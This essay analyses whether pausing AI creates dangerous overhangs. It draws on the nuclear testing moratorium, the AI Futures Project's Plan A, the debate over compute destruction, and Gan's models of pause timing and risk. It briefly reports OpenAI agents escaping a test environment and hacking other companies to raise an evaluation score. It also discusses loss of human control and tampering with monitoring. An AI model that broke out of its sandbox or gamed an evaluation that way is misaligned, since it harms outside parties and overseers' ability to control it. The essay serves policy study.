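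The moratorium ended abruptly. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists on July 10, 1961, that testing would resume. Moscow announced the decision on August 30, and the tests began at the start of September. Khalturin and colleagues give these figures for atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya:

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2 | 24 | 24 | 35 |
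| Total yield in megatons | 4.5 | 16.2 | 86.2 | 132.7 |

The Soviets carried out as many tests there in 1961 as in 1958, with more than five times the total yield. One 50-megaton bomb, Tsar Bomba, accounts for more than half of the 1961 yield, but even without it the total would have more than doubled.

It is less clear whether the jump passed the earlier trend. The Soviet Union's total yearly yield was about 2 megatons in 1955, 16 in 1958, 88 in 1961 and 141 in 1962. If it had kept growing by its average yearly increase from 1955 to 1958, it would have reached only 31 megatons in 1961, and the actual figure was nearly three times that. But if it had kept roughly doubling every year, it would have reached 141 megatons in 1961, a year earlier than it did. By this second trend, a moratorium of almost three years caused a delay of about one year, so the yield only partly caught up. A trend based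 on four years is weak evidence for either reading, and 1958 may have been unusually busy because the Soviets were hurrying to test before the moratorium.

Tsar Bomba shows how quickly a state can use what it has accumulated. Its designers took less than four months, partly because they already had some of the most difficult pieces. According to Wellerstein, they found the huge casing of an abandoned 1956 bomb in storage and combined it with a more efficient type of design that Soviet scientists had first tested in February 1958. The new bomb was the same size and weight as the old one but had more than twice the potential yield. No Soviet test before the moratorium had exceeded 3 megatons, so the national record rose about 17-fold over the fall of 1961.

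However, much of the 17-fold jump was possible before the moratorium. The 1956 bomb, with a planned yield of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons, was ready for testing two years before the moratorium began. Officials postponed the test because they were unsure how far the blast and fallout would reach, and they later had most of the bomb dismantled. Destructive power also rose less than energy did, because the distance a blast reaches grows with the cube root of the yield. At 17 times the energy, the blast reaches about 2.6 times as far. Similarly, a large increase in training compute brings a modest gain in capability.

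### How much better were the weapons?

Total yield measures scale, like the size of a training run. The quality of the designs is closer to capability, and it seems to have improved less dramatically. In January 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a group of American scientists led by the physicist Hans Bethe, reported on the Soviet tests of the previous fall. The declassified parts of the report describe nine tests of between about 1.5 and 5 megatons. Three appeared to be proof tests of devices from 1958, and a fourth was very similar to one. At least two others appeared to be modest but significant improvements. The remaining three left debris that differed markedly from the rest. So the Soviet Union tested a backlog of older designs, along with some that seem to have been new.

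Press reports made the gains sound larger. Time's *The Atom* reported that the Soviets could now get vastly more explosive energy per pound of weapon, and another Time article said that the moratorium and the new tests had badly cut the American lead. The Bethe group also called Soviet weapons technology highly sophisticated, but thought that the Soviets would need more tests to match American technology in one class of light weapons. Later, after reviewing some of the 1962 tests, the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), a US government panel, judged that the Soviets had somewhat extended their capabilities below one megaton, but that this was not of major military significance.

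Both countries observed the moratorium, but only the Soviet Union was ready for a large test series when it ended. In July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, a group of scientists, advised President Kennedy that no American test was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical, though it thought the Soviets had a strong incentive to test. When the Soviets resumed testing, the United States had only small underground tests ready. John Foster of the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that preparing a meaningful series on the Soviet scale would take about a year, and most experts whom Time consulted thought the Soviets had prepared for at least that long. The main American atmospheric series started in April 1962 and released about 40 megatons in total, less than Tsar Bomba alone.

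If an AI pause covered several countries, its end could likewise favor whichever country had quietly prepared for the restart. Each government would have reason to worry about the others' preparations, even if the technology advanced only modestly.

Accumulated bombs and designs explain only part of the Soviet surge. Khrushchev wanted to look tough during the Berlin crisis. In 1962 the Soviets may also have been hurrying to finish tests before the next restriction. Khalturin and colleagues report that the Soviets put almost all their resources at Novaya Zemlya into atmospheric tests while negotiating the treaty that banned them in 1963.

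The Berlin crisis makes it hard to isolate the effect of accumulated inputs in this case, much as the war does in the naval case. But people deciding whether to pause AI need to know the combined effect of accumulated inputs and a crisis. A confrontation between great powers is one of the likelier reasons for a pause to end suddenly, and it would also give governments a reason to use everything that had accumulated as fast as they could.

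### Does cheaper compute make AI different?

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI might jump after a pause even if most technologies don't. In many fields, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so a pause leaves little to catch up on. For AI, the bottleneck might be compute, which the commenter expects to keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier development.

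The commenter is right to look for technologies that depend on an input other people are improving for their own purposes. The land speed record depended on such an input, and it jumped. But "whether or not" is too strong. Fast cars account for practically none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers lost almost no business when the record attempts stopped. AI companies are among the chipmakers' main customers, so a pause that cut their spending would make the jump smaller, though it probably wouldn't prevent one.

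A cap on training runs has more in common with the testing moratorium. Governments kept building bombs they couldn't test because the bombs were useful as a deterrent, and companies would keep buying chips because they are useful for inference. In both cases the restricted activity could restart within weeks. But AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, whereas nuclear weapons don't help anyone design better ones, so these histories don't show how much a jump in AI might speed up further AI progress.

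One reader suggested looking at patents instead. When an important patent on an input expires, the price can fall quickly, and manufacturers can use much more of the input. There have been many of these expiries, their dates are known years in advance, and no war or crisis causes them. Studying them could therefore show much better than a few dramatic episodes how often a jump follows and how large it tends to be.

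## What if AI development is paused while compute keeps growing?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for slowing AI, and it deliberately lets compute grow. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to slow progress in algorithms while they build far more data centers than the world has today. The deal is meant to prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. History offers little guidance on how much faster such an explosion would go with more compute, so the debate about Plan A depends on rough estimates.

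### How Plan A would work

Without a deal, the companies in the scenario would build superintelligence in 2030. (Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.) The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find about 98.5% of those. The chips go into data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Both countries keep AI capabilities below a ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and huge numbers of these AIs then work on how to make superintelligence safe before it arrives in 2040.

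Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Lawfare in August that there would be two types of data center. Those serving customers would keep their work private, but slow links between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Those used for research and training would publish all their activity, so that anyone could check whether a company was breaking the rules. Publication should also weaken the incentive to invent better algorithms, because competitors could copy them, but it probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough by itself. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, a team member, has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

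Another commenter there doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. They imagine an Indian company that describes a promising new technique too vaguely for outsiders to reproduce. The American regulator is small and busy with other complaints, and by the time it takes up the case, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. If algorithms normally become 3.5 times as efficient each year, ten years at half that pace would still make them about 500 times as efficient. Companies would already be using those gains, so the gains wouldn't add to the overhang. But if the deal later collapsed, the race would resume with much more capable AI.

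### Why its authors prefer compute to new algorithms

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says he suspects much of the danger comes from changes in how AI systems work. He thinks the risk rises only slightly if developers keep the same basic design but make models larger and run more copies. A new design could make existing safety methods useless, especially if AI systems invented it.

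He also wants spare compute to offset what he calls safety taxes, the efficiency developers give up for safer systems. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can read and monitor. Future models may instead reason in internal numbers, known as neuralese, because this is more efficient. Suppose the readable method needs ten times as much compute for the same result. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers can make up the difference in under a year and a half. If compute doesn't grow, they have to accept a large loss of capability or much slower work.

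Kokotajlo also argues that people can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. This matters if the deal fails or if regulators discover that they have allowed something dangerous.

Safety taxes can create an overhang. If a lab uses a readable method that needs ten times as much compute as another method it knows of, it has a tenfold algorithmic overhang. If the deal collapsed, the lab could train a model with the more efficient method and then get ten times as much out of the same chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, points to a broader version of this problem. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching new algorithms as long as they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The banned methods would therefore accumulate in public, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all almost at once.

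### The dry tinder objection

Davidson agrees that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than adding new algorithms, but he objects that the added compute would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to help study it. If the fire gets in, it spreads far faster than it would have without those structures.

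Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Compute therefore grows roughly 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He also reports the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the pause collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. By 2040 compute would have grown tenfold four times, so the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which he rounds to 600.

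The general formula is

speed-up = (growth in compute)ᵃ

where the exponent *a* measures how much research depends on compute. Five times faster for every tenfold increase means that *a* is about 0.7. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster and a hundred times the compute would make it ten times faster. In that case *a* is 0.5, and speed rises as the square root of compute. The table applies both exponents to an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030. Its first row replaces the scenario's growth in compute with the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI recently measured.

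| | Growth in compute | If each tenfold rise gives 5× speed | If speed rises as the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033, at the recent growth rate | 18× | 7× faster: 7 weeks | 4× faster: 12 weeks |
| 2033, in Plan A | 100× | 25× faster: 15 days | 10× faster: 5 weeks |
| 2040, in Plan A | 10,000× | 625× faster: 14 hours | 100× faster: 4 days |

The choice of exponent changes the speed-up by a factor of 2.5 in 2033 and by more than 6 in 2040. The assumed growth of compute matters about as much. Plan A's fivefold yearly growth is nearly twice the recent rate, presumably because AI and robots help build the factories and data centers. Depending on where growth falls within the range for the later 2030s, compute could grow between 2,500-fold and 40,000-fold in total by 2040. With the two exponents, this gives a speed-up of between 50 and 1,600 times.

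The higher figures are also doubtful because some research takes time however many chips are available. A training run has to finish before anyone can learn from it, and an experiment in the physical world may take weeks. If 5% of a year-long explosion, or 18 days, consisted of steps that compute couldn't shorten, the explosion would always take at least 18 days. AI researchers might find ways around some of these steps, but that would take time too. A formula that works for a tenfold increase in compute could easily fail for a 10,000-fold increase.

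Davidson's conclusion holds despite most of these doubts, although his most striking numbers may not. Even the mildest case in the table shortens a year to three months, and a government that would struggle to respond in a year would do much worse in three months. He also points out that the compute of 2030 might be too little for an explosion to happen at all. In that case, the deal would make an explosion possible by adding chips.

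A high exponent makes a collapse of the Plan A deal look more dangerous, but it also makes secret cheating look less dangerous. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could go to a secret project in either country. If a tenfold increase in compute makes research five times faster, a project with 1.5% of the compute would work about 19 times more slowly than one that had all of it, compared with 8 times more slowly under the square-root rule. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that people who think progress depends heavily on compute should also think it relatively easy to govern.

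The deal could also collapse without a secret project. As compute and published algorithms spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries would become able to set off a very fast intelligence explosion, which Davidson thinks would make the deal less stable. If any of them could reach superintelligence within a week, each would have a reason to move first for fear that another was about to.

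### Destroying the new compute

The AI Futures Project's plan addresses this problem with mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal began, which would leave both with roughly the compute they had at the start.

Kokotajlo described two ways of doing this to 80,000 Hours. One is a kill switch. A new American chip would work only while it kept receiving coded messages from China, and a new Chinese chip would need messages from the United States. The other is to build new data centers near the rival country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's nearby sites, and the operators would presumably wreck the chips first to keep them out of the rival's hands. He recommends using both methods, since politicians may distrust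 a switch that someone could hack. He is open to other locations, but he doesn't want China to have to fire missiles at Northern Virginia, because that could start a world war.

Davidson doubts that the victim of a violation would detect it in time. If an explosion takes 14 hours, or even four days, it could be over before anyone has confirmed what is happening. A cheating country could also keep copying its improved models and algorithms to a safe place. Destroying its data centers would then return its compute to the old level but not its software, so it would have a head start in rebuilding.

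Kokotajlo answers that under Plan A, research data centers would publish logs of their activity as it happened, with rival companies and governments all watching, instead of depending on monthly inspections. That is a good answer to a company openly trying something reckless, but a weaker one to a government that has tampered with the monitoring equipment, which is one of the possibilities Davidson raises. Such a government might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the equipment. Davidson proposes training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but he admits that this is tricky because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for flaws too.

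Acting quickly enough could be just as hard. A country planning to cheat might disable the kill switches in advance and fly in troops to defend its sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centers. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, the United States might be able to reach only some of its data centers, and China the others. The United States would then have to rely on China to stop Europe from cheating, and couldn't stop them if both cheated together.

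His greatest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. With compute, the fear of retaliation would protect the cheater, because if China destroyed American data centers to punish a violation, the United States would destroy China's. This exchange would also reduce China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the chips that countries keep in "cold storage", where the other side can't destroy them, and China has only 8%.

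The losses would also be enormous in absolute terms. If compute has grown 10,000-fold, returning to the 2030 level means destroying 99.99% of it. By then, AI would be doing most of the work, and only a small minority of Americans would have paid jobs (8% in the mid-2030s, according to the scenario). Davidson adds that the chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheater could quickly rebuild.

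When 80,000 Hours put this objection to Kokotajlo, he agreed that the cost would be huge but said it was intentional. If destroying a rival's compute were cheap, governments would be tempted to do it in ordinary disputes, for example over tariffs. If it were very expensive, they would do it only to stop something that frightened them more than the cost, such as a rival about to gain total dominance. He admitted that if an American company had a fairly convincing argument that its path to superintelligence was safe, other countries might be too timid to destroy anything, and the United States could ignore their threats. He thinks the world would still be better off than it is now, because it would have had several extra years to study the problem and examine the company's argument.

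That reply works only if governments judge the danger well, and Kokotajlo says his main worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The threat to destroy compute would also become less believable over time, because destroying it would do more damage as the economy came to depend more on AI. Meanwhile, the growing stock of compute would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous, so the deal would rely more heavily on the threat. To keep the threat believable, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers without asking anyone, but governments would have to trust those systems with an extraordinary amount of power.

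Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without the safeguard, at greater risk, and that frightened countries might fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway. He also thinks Davidson's alternative, to stop building data centers and let algorithms improve slowly, is very reasonable.

### Slowing down in one country

Plan A needs a deal with China, but much of the pressure for a slowdown in the summer of 2026 came from inside American companies. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the world might have to pace AI development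 to give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It argues that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed it. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it (statement in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

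Kokotajlo has since said he partly regrets writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until China agrees. In August his team at the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four rules that the United States could impose by itself. None would take chips away from AI companies or stop them from buying more.

| Rule | What labs could still do | What would accumulate |
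|---|---|---|
| All compute must serve outside customers | Earn revenue and make models cheaper to run | Chips, data for later training, efficiency gains |
| At least 70% must serve customers and 25% must go to published safety research | Spend 5% on capabilities research | Chips that are busy with other work |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Train and sell newer models | Newer models that can't yet do research |
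| Each company must stay below a level of risk set by the government | Anything that outside assessors consider safe enough | Whatever the assessors rule out |

The first rule amounts to a pause, and the team sees it as a stopgap. The team notes that companies might use the time to produce data for later training runs. Under the second rule, auditors would check how labs use their compute. Safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research, so the team would require labs to publish their safety work. Labs would then have much less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research. Even so, the team assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

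The nine-month rule creates a different kind of overhang. A lab would keep training better models but couldn't use them as researchers, and if the rule ended, it could switch to the newest ones the same day. At the pace of progress that Ho and colleagues measured, nine months of improvement is worth about as much as a twelvefold increase in training compute. Ending the rule could therefore make the AIs doing research considerably better, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

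### When research gets its share back

Under the second rule, a lab moves chips to other work and can later move them back. Kokotajlo guesses that AI companies now use about half their compute for research and training. Suppose a lab has been using 50% of its compute for capabilities research, the rule cuts this to 5%, and a court later strikes the rule down. If the lab returns to 50%, its research compute rises tenfold without any new chips. With the same two exponents as before, its research would go three to five times faster.

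Smaller cuts would allow smaller jumps. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo tentatively suggested requiring labs to spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and training. He thought this might slow progress by 25% or 50%, which is close to the 37% to 47% that the two exponents imply.

| Proposal | Research share under the rule | Research share afterwards | Rise in research compute | Rise in research speed |
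|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's 80/20 split | 20% | 50% | 2.5× | 1.6–1.9× |
| Larsen and Dean's example lab | 19% | 64% | 3.4× | 1.8–2.4× |
| 70% customers, 25% safety | 5% | 50% | 10× | 3.2–5× |

If the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, the effective research share under the strictest rule is 10%, and the jump in the bottom row is fivefold instead of tenfold.

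These jumps happen even if the rule lasts only briefly, whereas the overhang from a freeze starts at zero and builds up. The next table shows how each changes over time if the lab's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year. It gives research compute relative to the level just before the rule.

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute under the 5% rule | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.8 |
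| Research compute if the rule ends then | 1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 |
| Jump when the 5% rule ends | 10× | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Jump if a rule had frozen research compute at 1 | None | 2.6× | 6.8× | 18× |

Research compute could jump tenfold whenever the 5% rule was lifted, but the rule becomes less strict every year because the lab's total compute keeps growing. After about two years and five months, the lab would have as much research compute as it had before the rule. To keep research compute at its reduced level, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage, and each reduction would make the eventual jump larger.

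For the danger that Davidson describes, the second row matters more than the third. A tenfold rise on the first day only returns the lab to where it was the day before the rule began, and any research compute beyond that comes from chips it bought in the meantime. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up, so a purely American slowdown could last only about that long. Research compute could by then grow to 2.6 times its old level, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take six or seven months. That is a real acceleration, but a small one compared with Plan A's two to five weeks in 2033. The team says that destroying compute is less important for domestic pacing. However, it also hopes that other countries will join, and an international slowdown could last long enough for the overhang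 to grow much larger.

The speed of the switch would depend on the lab's customers and hardware. Raising capabilities research from 5% back to 50% of its compute would mean taking 45% from other work. The lab would probably start with the 25% that the rule had reserved for safety research, because that brings in no revenue. This alone would raise capabilities research to 30%, a sixfold increase, without turning away any customers. Ending the rule could therefore cut safety research most sharply just as progress sped up.

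To reach 50%, the lab would also have to cut the share serving customers from 70% to 50%. Kokotajlo expects the extra inference capacity to make AI somewhat cheaper while the rule is in force. Businesses would get used to the lower prices, and many might have contracts that guaranteed them service, so this part of the switch could take months.

The government could make it even slower by requiring the chips reserved for customers to have slow links, as in Plan A. That would hinder large training runs much more than it would hinder AI agents, which mostly do inference. If AIs were already doing most of the research, the lab could put many more of them to work as soon as the rule ended, but a shortage of chips for training and experiments would still limit what they could achieve.

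The government could also phase out the rule, unless a court or Congress ended it abruptly. If the research share doubled every three months, it would rise from 5% to 50% in ten months, and auditors could watch what happened at each step.

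## Is a late, fast advance more dangerous than a steady one?

The last premise of the overhang objection is that the same progress is safer when it comes slowly. Phasing out a rule is better than ending it overnight only if this is true, and it is less obvious than it sounds. A fast advance leaves developers less time to catch mistakes, but they also spend fewer months running dangerous models at each level, so there is less time for something to go wrong before they reach the next one.

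### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up over time at a given level of capability. For example, a powerful model could escape human control in any month that a company runs it. Step hazard comes with each advance, because developers don't yet know the properties of a stronger model when they train it. They take that risk once per model, however long they keep it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day spent high up and each stretch of the climb carry their own risk.

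A hazard here is the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11%. For a climb from weaker to stronger AI,

cumulative hazard = sum over all levels of (state hazard per month × months at that level + step hazard of reaching it)

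In this formula, speed affects only the number of months the climb takes. A lab that climbs at half the speed doubles its state hazard and leaves its step hazard unchanged. If the formula captured all the risk, a faster climb to the same level would always be safer. Anyone who fears a fast climb after a pause must therefore believe either that a step becomes more dangerous when developers take it quickly, or that people would use the extra months of a slower climb to make AI safer.

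### How much of the delay a lab makes up

Gan models one frontier lab during the takeoff period, the AI Futures Project's term for the time between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The lab's compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so growing compute doubles research speed every year. Better models also speed up research, tenfold by the end of the period.

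During a pause the lab does no capability research, but its compute keeps growing. Because that growth doubles research speed every 12 months, the amount of research the lab could have done by month *t* is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. The full-speed climb therefore takes

2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research

If the lab pauses for the first 12 months, it has to do the same amount between month 12 and some later month T:

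2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83, so T = 12 × log₂ 3.83 = 23.2

(The help from better models drops out of the calculation because it depends on how capable the models are, not on the date.) The last milestone arrives 5.2 months late instead of 12, and the climb takes 11.2 months instead of 18. The result is about halfway between the catch-up and resume models that Stein-Perlman described. The same formula gives these figures for longer pauses:

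| Pause at the start | Length of the climb afterwards | Delay to the last milestone | Time spent in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 0.8 months |

Gan's compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's total, the climb after a 12-month pause would take 12.6 months.

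### Why an early pause lowers the modeled risk

Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

In Gan's scenario, a late, fast advance is less dangerous than a steady one because the lab waits while the hazard is low. The first model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. By the end of a full-speed advance, one day with the newest model carries as much state hazard as eight months with the first. After the pause, the lab advances faster than it would have otherwise, about twice as fast at first and 35% faster at the end. It therefore spends less time at the dangerous upper levels, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201.

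A lab that pauses later waits with a more dangerous model. This danger cancels out the benefit of a pause that begins at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. At month 12.8 the lab is only a third of the way up the capability scale, but the state hazard is already nearly ten times what it was at the start. By Gan's formulas, a 12-month pause that began halfway up the scale, at about month 15, would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 83%.

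Steady slowdowns do worse than the early pause under the same assumption. If a rule cut capability research from 50% to 7.7% of the lab's compute for the whole period, the climb would take 30 months and the risk would rise by 5.4 points. Gan also tests a stricter version of the rule that makes labs do research with older models, with a lag of 21 months instead of nine. This version raises the risk by 16.8 points because it adds most of its delay near the top of the climb.

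These numbers depend on judgments. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that state and step hazard each account for half the danger. Gan notes that other estimates of the risk are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If the full-speed risk were 25%, the early pause would lower it by 2.7 percentage points instead of 4.7, but the break-even date would still be month 12.8.

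### If fast advances are disproportionately dangerous

The result also depends on how step hazard varies with speed. Gan makes it proportional to speed, so a lab that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard per month for half as many months. The total is the same at any speed, so the overhang does no harm through step hazard.

Suppose instead that step hazard rises with the square of speed. A lab that advances at speed 1 for two years accumulates 1² + 1² = 2 units of step hazard. If it stops for a year and makes the same progress in the next year at speed 2, it accumulates 0² + 2² = 4 units. Whenever step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, a steady pace is the safest way to cover a given distance in a given time, which is the mathematical basis for the worry about overhangs.

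The table applies both rules to Gan's scenario, still on the assumption that safety research achieves nothing. The square rule matches the proportional one at full speed, so both start from 75%.

| Pause at the start | Risk if step hazard is proportional to speed | Risk if it rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
| 24 months | 65% | 85% |
| 36 months | 62% | 95% |

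Longer pauses keep lowering the risk under the proportional rule, but under the square rule a three-year pause makes catastrophe nearly certain. A 12-month pause breaks even if the step hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a similar condition for technology in general. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they find that bringing dangerous experiments forward doesn't change the cumulative risk from them, but that faster growth increases this risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

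Nobody has measured which rule holds for AI. The proportional rule makes sense if the danger lies in the unknown properties of each new model, because a lab meets the same unknowns whether it trains the models over one year or two. But some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. If thorough testing takes six weeks and new models arrive every three weeks, the lab has to skip tests or let them overlap. A lab with a large overhang might also skip the intermediate models, whose failures could have warned it about the next ones. So danger probably rises more than proportionally once progress outpaces testing. Full-speed progress in Gan's scenario may already outpace testing, since the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in under three months.

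Gan also assumes that state hazard depends on a model's capability but not on how many copies are running. After a pause, a lab has more chips at every level of capability, so it can run more copies. If state hazard rose in proportion to the lab's compute, the 12-month pause would raise the risk to about 82%, even with step hazard proportional to speed. That may be too pessimistic, because copies of one model share the same flaws, and a thousand may not be a thousand times as dangerous as one. But the 4.7-point fall in risk clearly depends on more than one convenient assumption.

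### What a lab can learn during a pause

If safety research works, it matters more than any of this. Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the hazard of every later model. The AI Futures Project guesses that requiring companies to prove their systems safe enough would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan infers from this that a month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

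With research that productive, Gan finds that a 12-month pause near the start cuts the risk to 20% if the lab moves its capability researchers' compute to safety. The lab then resumes at the fastest pace its larger stock of chips allows. If it instead pauses right at the start and then keeps to the original 18-month pace, the risk falls to 15%. Most of the difference probably comes from pace, because the slower advance leaves almost seven more months for safety research. Moving faster after a pause therefore increases the risk when safety research is productive, although it reduces the risk when that research is useless.

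After a year's pause, the lab's compute has quadrupled, so it can keep capability research at the old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In the most cautious version, the lab does only safety research during the pause and puts all its spare compute into safety afterwards. This lowers the risk to 2%, but customers get no service for 30 months.

Gan considers two promises that a regulator might want to make. The first is to keep risk to no more than about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan shows that no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The most cautious version keeps both if research is at least 69% as productive. A regulator would have to choose the rules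 without knowing the true figure.

The best time to pause depends on how safety research works. If a month of research is equally useful at any capability level, and what researchers learn from weak models still applies to strong ones, the lab should pause at the start. If stronger models make the research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the best time to start the pause is around month nine. Stein-Perlman's view that time is most useful near the end fits those assumptions. But pausing near the top of the capability range is risky because the lab holds a dangerous model throughout and gains nothing if the research fails.

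### How an overhang could end the pause early

An overhang can also do harm before a pause ends. If two rival countries have agreed to stop, the more chips each accumulates, the faster it could advance if it secretly restarted. Gan (2026) works out in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long an agreement can last as these stocks grow.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. Copying the leader's methods supplies 81% of its initial progress, and its own research supplies the rest. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. If both pause, the gap stays the same, but the follower's compute keeps growing. If the follower secretly restarted after a two-year pause, it would catch up in 5.7 months.

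Inspectors therefore have less and less time to find a violation while the other country can still respond. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats without being answered, and 1.0 if both race. If p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheater in time, cheating doesn't pay when

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which means that p must be at least 32%. As the time available shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive to keep p that high. But neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the costs Gan assumes, the two limits meet when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

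| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes safer and both countries will spend more to protect it, so it lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. Plan A's proposed five-year pause would run past all these dates.

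The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost without evidence to guide him or her. The paper also assumes that merely overtaking a paused leader is a decisive gain, even though in its own example the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that beats top experts. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of racing and cooperating with those from the 75% scenario, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It can't start earlier because a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating, and the follower would know that.

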